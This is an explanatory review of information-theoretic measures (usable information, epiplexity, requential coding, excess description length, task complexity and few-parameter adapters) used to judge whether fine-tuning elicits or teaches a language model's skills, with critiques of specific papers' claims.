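I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line defines usable information as how much the input helps the best predictor in the family V. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only programs that can read plain English, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its sender's plans until it is decrypted. Processing can therefore create usable information, which is why we train networks to produce good representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a representation has high total information about a property but encodes it in such a convoluted way that little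 is usable.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They fine-tune a model twice, once on inputs with their labels (giving *g′*) and once on the same labels with blank inputs (giving *g*). The score of a new example is

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

where PVI stands for pointwise V-information. If the right label has probability one third without the input and 90% with it, the score is about 1.43 bits. If seeing the input lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −1.74 bits, so the model would have done better not to look. The average over all examples is the usable information. For BERT on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the examples it got right scored 3.03 bits higher on average than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring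 examples turned out to have incorrect labels.

A high PVI may reflect what the model learned from the training set rather than what it already knew, because both versions of the model train on the whole set before anyone computes the score. This makes PVI less useful for finding out which individual facts a model already held, even though it gives each example its own score.

Usable information also does not account for how many examples the learner needed. Pimentel and Cotterell proposed a version that does. They train two predictors on the same *N* examples, one with the representation and one without it, and subtract the first one's loss from the second's. Repeating this for many values of *N* gives a new learning curve, which starts at zero and can become negative. With very few examples, the probe predicted grammatical relations worse with BERT and its relatives than with no representation,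 because it overfitted, while fastText still helped. With enough English data, random word vectors slowly approached fastText's score on part-of-speech tags. The theory requires this because both kinds of vector identify the word, so they differ only in how quickly a predictor can learn from them.

### Separating structure from noise

The online code length of a dataset mixes regularities that a model can learn with randomness that it can't. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is an attempt to count only the regularities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduced it in January 2026. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimizes

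length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of the winning program is the dataset's epiplexity. The second term is the dataset's time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable within the time limit. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A string that repeats 01 forever has little of either.

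Cellular automata illustrate how epiplexity relates to learning speed. A cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells, and a fixed rule updates each cell at every step based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict how a random row would look after 48 steps. The loss dropped almost immediately and stayed low under rule 15, never dropped under rule 30, and fell slowly throughout training under rule 54. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, but only rule 54 had high epiplexity. The model learned little when the loss fell immediately or didn't fall at all.

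The time limit also matters, because the structure in a dataset depends partly on the observer's computing power. With unlimited computing power, someone could in principle simulate rule 30 and predict it perfectly. The definition also allows the program to use an existing model. Epiplexity would then count only what the data add to that model, which is close to what a tester of latent knowledge wants to know. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* mentions this use for pretrained language models but does not pursue it.

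### Paying only for disagreement

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs. The area above the final loss is an easy estimate, but only a heuristic one. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, published a full account of the stricter alternative in July. They begin by splitting the expected length of the online code into two parts:

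expected code length = entropy of the data + sum over steps of KL(truth ‖ model)

Here KL(truth ‖ model) is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data with the model's predictions instead of perfect ones. The length of the online code overstates how much the model learns in two ways. A million fair coin flips take a million bits to send, even though there is nothing to learn from them. Each step also adds the model's entire remaining KL to the code length, although training on one batch removes only a small part of it.

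Requential coding avoids both costs by letting the model write its own training data:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a student model and the same random seed, so both can generate the same endless list of sample texts from it.
2. Alice also has a teacher model, usually one that is training on real data. She picks a text from the list by a rule that makes her picks statistically equivalent to samples from the teacher, and sends Bob only its position in the list.
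3. Bob looks up the text, both train their students on it, and they repeat the process with the updated student.

Each message takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, plus a small overhead. When the teacher and student agree, Alice sends almost nothing, however random the text is. Bob ends up with the trained student and never needs the teacher.

In tests on models with 100 million parameters, the requential code took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per word fragment, character or pixel than the online code. The online code was longer than the parameters themselves would be at 32 bits each, and its length was similar for random strings, images and text. The requential code showed very little learnable structure in random strings, a substantial amount in images and the most in text.

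Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models reach a given loss with a shorter code, even though they have more parameters. Because the models differed in size but not in training data, the shorter code reflects better learning. A short code in other comparisons may therefore also reflect better learning rather than knowledge.

Requential coding measures the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. The code length never decreases, so it still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot. Using the code to actually send a model could also be prohibitively slow. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither the online code nor the requential code naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could guide training directly.

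### What the measures can reveal about prior knowledge

Mutual information doesn't depend on which model reads the message, so the informed model, the quick learner and the slow learner from the clerks' code example all get the same score.

Usable information depends on what the experimenter includes in V. If V includes everything that fine-tuning on thousands of examples could produce, the three models tie again, because even the slow learner eventually learns the rule. If V includes only the unmodified model with a choice of prompts, and no prompt states the rule or gives an example of it, only the informed model can score well. A high score would then be good evidence of latent knowledge, but this test rules out learning, so it doesn't measure learning speed. It would also miss the knowledge if none of the prompts worked.

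Sample complexity and SDL measure how far a model starts from a stated level of skill. A small value doesn't show why the distance was short. Both the informed model and the quick learner needed at most two words. In bits, the informed model could even look worse, because it also has to stop answering with a paragraph of history. A requential code that started from a pretrained student would have a similar weakness, because it would count all the information that fine-tuning added without separating bits about the format of the answer from bits about the code.

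SDL or sample complexity at a stated target is the best of these measures to use as evidence of prior knowledge, because neither changes when someone collects more data. The whole curve is also worth publishing, so that readers can calculate the other measures and try other targets. Neither number means much without a second curve, from the same task and training procedure, for a model whose prior knowledge is not in doubt.

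Fine-tuning datasets are often too small for a model to reach any sensible target, and the best achievable loss is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues therefore use a baseline that anyone can measure, the final model's loss on new examples. The resulting quantity, excess description length, can be computed for every training run, but its baseline changes with the amount of training.

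## Does fine-tuning bring out a skill or teach it?

Donoway and colleagues devised excess description length (EDL) to answer this question from ordinary training records. They expect a model to need few bits of information to start showing a skill it already has, and many bits to acquire one it lacks. EDL counts those bits by comparing the model's predictions during training with its predictions afterwards:

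EDL = L(online) − *n* × L(test)

L(online) is the online code length of the *n* training labels, and L(test) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same task. Suppose a model's losses add up to 400 bits on its first pass through 1,000 examples, and the finished model averages 0.25 bits per example on a test set. Encoding 1,000 new labels with the finished model would take 250 bits, so the EDL is 150 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret this as the amount of information the model absorbed from the training labels that also helps it with new examples.

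### From training log to EDL

The training log gives the code length, so the experimenter only has to measure the finished model's loss on a test set. Later passes through the data don't count toward the code length, but they can raise EDL by lowering the test loss. In the example above, if a few more passes lower the test loss from 0.25 to 0.2 bits, EDL rises from 150 to 200 bits. Training for too long lowers EDL, because a model that starts to memorize its examples usually gets worse on new ones. To compare runs of different sizes, Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of examples, scored word fragments or trainable parameters.

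A single run gives only an estimate, so they recommend reporting its uncertainty. The size of the test set matters a lot because the formula multiplies any error in the average test loss by *n*, the number of training examples. If losses vary from one example to the next by about 1 bit, a test set of 1,000 examples gives an average off by about 0.03 bits. With 10,000 training examples, that becomes an error of about 300 bits in EDL, which could easily hide a skill that took 20 bits to bring out.

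### When EDL is negative

Training should not destroy information about a task, so a measure of absorbed information, such as EDL, should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if the training algorithm is "population-monotonic", meaning that no update makes the model worse, on average, at the task. Each training example is new to the model on the first pass, so the expected loss on it equals the model's average loss on the task at that moment. Expected EDL is therefore a sum of gaps, one per example, between the model's average loss at that moment and the finished model's average loss. If the model never gets worse, none of these gaps is negative, so their sum isn't either.

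The condition holds for some simple learning problems when the training steps are small enough. It can fail when the steps are too large or when training continues until the model memorizes its examples. For a neural network it is an assumption, and repeated passes over the data make it less reliable because the later updates no longer use fresh examples. A clearly negative EDL suggests that training has harmed the model's general predictions, or that the training and test examples come from different distributions.

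Yang and colleagues subtract the finished model's loss on the training labels from the code length. In classical settings, where the finished model is the one that fits those labels best, the result can't be negative for any dataset. But if a network has memorized random labels, its training loss is close to zero, so the result is almost the whole code length. EDL excludes memorization, which suits the question of whether a model has a skill.

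EDL is also closely related to surplus description length (SDL). If the target loss is the best that any setting of the model's parameters can achieve, written L*, then

EDL = SDL − *n* × (L(test) − L*)

so EDL is never larger than SDL on average. Donoway and colleagues prove that the two converge per example as the dataset grows, provided that training approaches the best achievable loss. The totals can still drift apart. If the gap between L(test) and L* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the difference between the totals grows in proportion to √*n*. The two measures differ most for a model that learns nothing. Its SDL grows with every example, while its EDL stays at zero.

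Both measures depend on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of gradient descent from the same starting point, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. In a simple problem, the slower run needs about ten times as many examples to reach the same predictions, so its EDL is about ten times as large. They regard this as a strength, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the model knew beforehand, because the model's prior knowledge was the same in both runs. EDL values are comparable only between runs that use the same training procedure.

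### Random labels and rare skills

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain how EDL behaves. In the simplest one, every label is random. Nothing the model learns from the training labels helps with the test labels, so a model that starts with uniform predictions and keeps them has an EDL of zero. They also report that EDL fell to near zero in real fine-tuning runs when they shuffled the labels.

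However, a pretrained model may not start with uniform predictions. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) gave language models sequences of 64 word fragments drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, but Pythia-70M, a small open model, needed 1,958 bits on average to encode each one before training, because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. If training makes the model's predictions more uniform, it will predict new random sequences better too, so its EDL will be positive even though there is no skill to learn. Shuffled labels are therefore a sound control only if the model's predictions already reflect which answers are possible and how often each occurs.

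Another toy model covers skills that few examples require. If a rule applies to 1% of questions and learning it saves 5 bits on each of them, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. EDL on a broad dataset can therefore be tiny even when a model has learned something important. A tester worried about one dangerous skill should compute EDL on examples of that skill alone.

### How much can one label reveal?

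Suppose a learner is considering eight rules that it finds equally likely. For a certain input, one rule predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". If the label is "yes", the learner knows which rule is right, and a single yes-or-no label has removed 3 bits of uncertainty.

Donoway and colleagues generalize from cases like this, writing that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as log₂ *m*, for *m* equally likely rules, even when the label's entropy is small. This is wrong because mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Mutual information is the label's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the rule is known, and that remainder can't be negative.

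The mistake is to treat one lucky outcome as an average. In Shannon's theory, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains, an outcome with probability P has a surprise of log₂(1/P) bits, and entropy is the average surprise. In the example, "yes" has a probability of one eighth and a surprise of 3 bits. "No" has a probability of seven eighths and a surprise of 0.19 bits, and it eliminates only one rule. The average surprise is 0.54 bits, which is both the label's entropy and its mutual information with the rule.

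The formal proposition behind the claim has a related flaw. It assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both can hold only if the number of labels equals the number of rules. The proposition contrasts a small contribution to EDL, log₂ of the number of labels, with a large gain, log₂ of the number of rules, but its assumptions make the two equal.

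Much of the argument about learning from one example still holds. An improbable label can single out a rule, although its full surprise is then added to the code length, so EDL includes it. Labels for language models are also usually much longer than "yes" or "no". The three letters of NLE could carry up to 14 bits, and identifying the shift in clerks' code takes only 4.6 bits. A little information can also save many bits later. If two rules disagree on every input, the first label takes 1 bit to send and then saves 1 bit on every later label.

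For an ideal learner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, with rules that allow no exceptions, the bookkeeping is exact:

code length so far = log₂ (1 / prior) − log₂ (1 / posterior)

The prior is the probability the learner assigned to the right rule before training, and the posterior is the probability it assigns now. Once the learner is certain, the posterior is 1 and the last term is zero. A learner that became certain after 3 bits must therefore have assigned the right rule a probability of one eighth beforehand. So fast learning shows that the learner already favored the right rule, and by how much.

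Learning speed doesn't show why a model favored the right rule. In the clerks' code example, the informed model favored it because the rule was stored in its parameters, while the quick learner favored it because it was considering only 25 possible shifts. Donoway and colleagues describe a model as containing a capability when "the correct hypothesis is among a small set". By that standard the quick learner also contained clerks' code, although nobody had told it the shift.

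The code also uses no bits to send information in the inputs, because Alice and Bob both have them from the start. If a training question includes the instruction "shift each letter forward by eleven", a model that can follow instructions will assign a high probability to the correct answer. Its EDL will be low because the question contains the rule.

### Collecting a hundred concepts

Some skills consist of many separate pieces. In another of the toy models, a task has *K* unrelated concepts, and the learner has to see one example of each. A label costs Δ bits more if its concept is new to the learner. After *n* random examples, the share of concepts that the learner hasn't seen is about e^(−*n*/*K*). Adding up the extra cost of each new concept and subtracting *n* times the extra test loss gives

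EDL = *K*Δ [1 − (1 + *u*) e^(−*u*)], where *u* = *n*/*K*

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1 bit, the values are as follows.

| Examples | Concepts seen | Extra test loss (bits) | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39 | 0.61 | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.37 | 26.4 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83 | 0.17 | 53.4 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99 | 0.01 | 96.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

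EDL is small at first because the learner still does badly on most test examples, so the average reflects little of what it has learned. Total EDL eventually levels off at 100 bits, one for each concept, and EDL per example then falls because new examples only repeat what the learner knows. Donoway and colleagues link the acceleration to the point where the learner has seen every concept, at around *K* ln *K* examples, or 460 here. Under their formula, however, total EDL stops accelerating earlier, at 100 examples, and EDL per example peaks at 179.

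Unrelated concepts are like birth years in that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others, so even the fastest learner has to see each one. If a model's EDL per example fell from the very beginning on such a task, that would be good evidence that it already had the facts.

### The format comes first

Most fine-tuning teaches a model both how to format its answers and what to answer. Donoway and colleagues model format and skill separately, with the loss from each falling in a straight line. Suppose the format initially accounts for 4 bits of loss per example and takes 10 examples to learn, while the skill accounts for 2 bits and takes 1,000. EDL per example is then about 2 bits after 10 examples, 1 bit after 20 and 0.3 after 100. It is lowest at around 140 examples, rises back to 1 bit at 1,000, and then falls again.

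An experimenter who stopped at 100 examples would see the loss fall steadily, even though the model had learned only a tenth of the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer. Experimenters can also teach the format beforehand, for instance with clear instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

### The proposed signatures

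From the toy models and a companion set of experiments, Donoway and colleagues propose that elicitation and teaching leave different marks.

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls steadily | Rises at first |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | Small | Large |
| EDL per trainable parameter at which small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 bits | More than 1 bit |

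They report that the patterns in EDL held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, both for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and for a model trained on simple children's stories. *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that when a model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

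A tester could use these large differences, but the first signature depends on which dataset sizes the experiment covers. With a single pass through the data, EDL per example equals the average loss during training minus the final loss. It falls from the start only if the second example improves the loss by less than half as much as the first did. A learner that improves more evenly will show a rise, however few examples it needs in total. In the model with separate concepts, EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, or about nine examples for a task with five concepts. An experiment on that task whose smallest dataset had 20 examples would show only the fall, so its result would look like elicitation.

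A steady fall therefore means that most of the learning was over before the model finished training on the smallest dataset. On clerks' code, the informed model and the quick learner would both show a steady fall, since each masters the code within two words. An early rise is more informative in one respect, because it shows that the model needed many examples to become good at the task under that training procedure.

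### Teaching multiplication beforehand

The best evidence that prior knowledge causes these patterns comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew. Donoway and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a task showed the signature of teaching until they gave the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. Fine-tuning on the original task then showed the signature of elicitation, and the information at the threshold dropped by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments that link the patterns to whether a model has relevant prior knowledge.

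This experiment gives stronger evidence than comparing tasks that researchers only believe to be familiar or unfamiliar to a model, because the experimenters put the knowledge into the model themselves. It shows that having the skill is enough to produce the signature of elicitation. To diagnose an unknown model, though, a tester needs to know that models without the skill don't produce that signature, and the experiment doesn't establish this.

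The extra lessons in multiplication probably also made the model better at handling digits and long calculations in general, which could have sped up its learning on many arithmetic tasks. Giving another copy of the model the same amount of practice at a different operation would show how much of the drop was due to multiplication itself.

### How full is the adapter?

The third signature concerns adapters, which are small add-ons to a model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes those parameters and trains an adapter instead. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the smallest possible adapter has 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

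Donoway and colleagues found that adapters do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, by their figures, the threshold is a total EDL of 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and above 100,000 bits in teaching. A natural explanation is that the adapter has run out of capacity.

Tan and colleagues measured how much information adapters can store by training them to memorize the random sequences described above. For each sequence, every bit saved below 704 must be information that the adapter has stored about it. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Pretraining did not increase this capacity. Adapters stored slightly more on a frozen model with random parameters than on a pretrained one, once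 training could adjust the overall scale of the outputs.

By this measure, an adapter at the teaching threshold of 1 bit per parameter is a third to a half full, so lack of space could plausibly be limiting it. An adapter at the elicitation threshold is between 0.3% and 5% full. EDL leaves out what the adapter has memorized about individual training examples, so the adapter may be fuller than that, but it is hard to see how it could run out of room on a small dataset. The elicitation threshold may be low simply because elicitation involves few bits. If a task needs only 50 bits and adapters with fewer than 1,000 parameters can't do it, the threshold comes out at 0.05 bits per parameter, whatever the reason they fail. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for both thresholds is an open question.

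How much an adapter stores also depends on where it is placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on the layers that process each position separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter. A similarly sized adapter on the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text, stored only 0.53. A threshold of 1 bit is therefore unlikely to carry over from one kind of adapter to another. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead counts how many parameters an experimenter has to train, without converting them to bits.

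### Reading a small EDL

EDL measures how much a model's predictions improved, whether the model grasped the task or exploited a superficial pattern. Donoway and colleagues are clear that it does not measure knowledge or understanding. They also limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples include the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and a score for each, so there may be no list of labels for Alice to send.

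A small EDL is ambiguous by itself. In these four invented runs, each model trains on 1,000 examples.

| Run | Loss before (bits) | Loss after (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already shows the skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Training fails | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The skill appears after two examples | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| The skill improves evenly throughout | 3.0 | 0.1 | about 1,450 |

The first two runs have the same EDL, although one model is excellent at the task and the other can't do it. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare EDL with the improvement in performance. Dividing EDL by the improvement gives 2 examples for the third run and 500 for the fourth. A model that kept its starting loss for that many examples and then jumped straight to its final loss would have the same EDL.

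The third run also contradicts their description of EDL per example as an upper bound on how much training improves the average loss. EDL per example is about 0.006 bits in this run, while the improvement is 2.9 bits. EDL per example is a lower bound, because their own equation makes the total improvement equal to EDL per example plus another quantity that can't be negative under their assumptions. The faster a model learns, the further EDL per example falls below the true improvement.

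A tester should expect low EDL together with a large improvement from a model with latent knowledge. But the third run would look the same for a model that had never seen the task but learned it quickly.

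## How little must be added before a model can do a task?

EDL counts the useful bits that a model takes in over a whole training run. Other researchers have looked for the smallest addition that lets a model do a task, whether a few examples, a few trainable parameters or a short program. If a tiny addition lets a failing model succeed, the model presumably already had most of what the task requires.

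### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known version of this idea concerns post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining, including fine-tuning. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

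They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most of these came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

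This is good evidence that a model needs little training to learn an assistant's manner, but weaker evidence about what the model already knew. The workers chose the answer they preferred, and style can affect that choice as much as substance. A thousand examples can also carry a lot of information. These contained about 750,000 word fragments, so even at one bit per fragment they would carry 750,000 bits.

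### Style first, reasoning later

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks with answers that a benchmark can check: math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores kept rising well past the first handful of examples and roughly followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/*b*), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each curve. If *b* were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise a score by about a quarter.

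They also compared training on LIMA's examples with training on examples of the task itself, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The model solved 46.5% of the test problems after training on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but only 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers with the prompt that LIMA's creators had used, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

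GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. Donoway and colleagues built the same order into their toy model of format and skill. The long improvement could be teaching, or elicitation that needs thousands of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both, writing that the models either improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. They found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private benchmark of the same kind, which makes it unlikely that the models improved because Llama 3 had seen the test problems in pretraining.

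Post-training can add facts. The same researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining cutoff. Fine-tuning on the events raised the pretrained model's accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 65%. A copy that had first practiced multi-step reasoning went from 32% to 81%, and the researchers conclude that such practice helps a model learn new facts. Their figures only partly support this, because the practiced copy gained 49 points and the other gained 57. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the practiced copy gained 54 points and the other gained 41. So the practice seems to have helped the model use information in its prompt more than it helped it store new information.

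Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, accepts half of the hypothesis. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert says post-training draws out and amplifies valuable behavior in the pretrained model, much as Formula 1 teams make a car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial", because post-training can greatly improve scores on difficult reasoning tests. Lambert also acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing which skills are entirely new.

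### The length of the shortest program

Part of this dispute is about words, because neither side has said exactly what counts as "knowledge" or a "capability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of a computer program. A task T consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ (another word for parameters), they define three quantities:

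C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it may use the weights

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The conditional task complexity is the length of the shortest program that can do a task using the model's weights. Subtracting it from the length of the shortest program that can do the task without the weights gives the amount of information the model contains about the task. Suppose the shortest program for solving 90% of grade-school math problems takes a billion bits without a certain model's weights and 5,000 bits with them. That model then contains all but 5,000 of the billion bits.

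I can't be negative, because a program with access to the model can ignore it, so access never makes the shortest program longer. A program without access can include its own compressed copy of the model, so C(T_δ) exceeds C(T_δ | θ) by at most the size of that copy plus a small constant. Apart from that constant, a model therefore can't contain more information about a task than its own compressed size.

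In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be. They set no cutoff and plot the best score they can get at each length.

The definition suits complex tasks, but clerks' code is simple. A single line of Python, under 500 bits long, can shift letters eleven places. By this measure, no model can contain more than about 500 bits of information about clerks' code, so the informed model and the slow learner can't differ much.

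### What half a kilobyte can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs among existing methods for adapting models. Some of their programs contain a prompt with instructions or worked examples. Others contain compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and trains the model on, much as Bob does in the online code. Unlike Bob, who already has the inputs, the program must contain the questions as well as the answers. The longest programs contain a finished adapter or a full set of new parameters. The length of a program includes its Python script and any data it loads, but not standard software libraries.

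The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). With an almost empty prompt, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. The table shows some results for longer programs.

| Model | Program length (bits) | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
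| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | about 50 billion | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | about 10,000 | close to 82.8% |

The program in the top row is 4,358 bits (545 bytes) long, and most of it is boilerplate code. The script for training on examples takes 2,832 bits and the script for prompting takes 3,704, so at most 1,526 bits can be examples or instructions. Running the unmodified model already takes a script of 2,952 bits. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

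These results are consistent with both sides of the earlier dispute. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and found that they don't. When the definition includes a target score, a short program can be enough to reach 70% on GSM8K even if higher scores require a much longer one. Olmo3-32B gained only six more points from a program almost 300 times as long, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that.

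*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines "superficial" differently and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the few-example studies don't show how far alignment is superficial. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, it counts knowledge as superficial only if a model can reach it by retraining its final output layer, and math reasoning does not qualify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining this layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that there is no reason to count only what one linear layer can read. Researchers had the same argument over weak and strong probes.

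### How loose are the bounds?

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, so every length in the table is an upper limit. Somebody may find a shorter program for the same score.

Such a limit can be very loose, as the 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 illustrate. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about that much space, so the program evidently contains all the fine-tuned parameters. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the whole GSM8K training set, including the extra problems they added, at about 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the same fine-tuning run should produce the same parameters at less than a thousandth of the length. They make a similar point against researchers who compress the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per parameter. The 50 billion bits are therefore weak evidence of how much of the skill SmolLM3 had before fine-tuning.

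C(T_δ) is harder to measure, because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves math problems without any pretrained model, and nobody knows how to do that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report no values of I. Their evidence shows how little someone has to add to a model. To conclude that the model supplies a great deal, we also have to assume that the task is very complex without it, which is plausible.

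In the bottom row of the table, SmolLM3 after post-training needed only about 10,000 bits to get close to its best score, and longer programs barely helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining accessible again. But the number of bits needed would also fall sharply if post-training had taught the skill from nothing, because the information would be in the weights either way. SmolLM3's post-training data came to roughly 150 gigabytes and included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop.

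### Thirteen trained parameters

Limiting the number of trainable parameters caps how much information training can add to a model. If training can change only 100 numbers of 16 bits each, it can add at most 1,600 bits, no matter how many examples the model trains on.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning can be achieved by training only some of the parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Across tasks, model families and sizes, the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered fitted an S-shaped logistic curve. Like program lengths, these counts are upper limits,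 since fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a frozen matrix W of the model to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and pick out the main directions in which it acts. The P's are fixed random matrices. Only the *v*'s are trainable, and because many layers can share them, the smallest possible adapter has one parameter.

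Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. The model made several attempts at each problem and received a reward when its final answer was right. It made about 90,000 attempts during training, but the 13 parameters occupy only 26 bytes, so they could retain no more than 208 bits of what it learned.

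Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks, including competition problems from AIME.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

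The same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here but 76% in the earlier experiment, which had a different set-up. Much of the 15-point gain there may therefore come from the model adjusting to the format of that test. The results on the harder benchmarks are more impressive, since training 13 parameters achieves about two-thirds of the average improvement from full training.

Morris and colleagues suggest, much as LIMA does, that the model may already have the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example toward writing longer solutions. Writing longer solutions is known to help with math, and an instruction to do so could plausibly fit into a few numbers.

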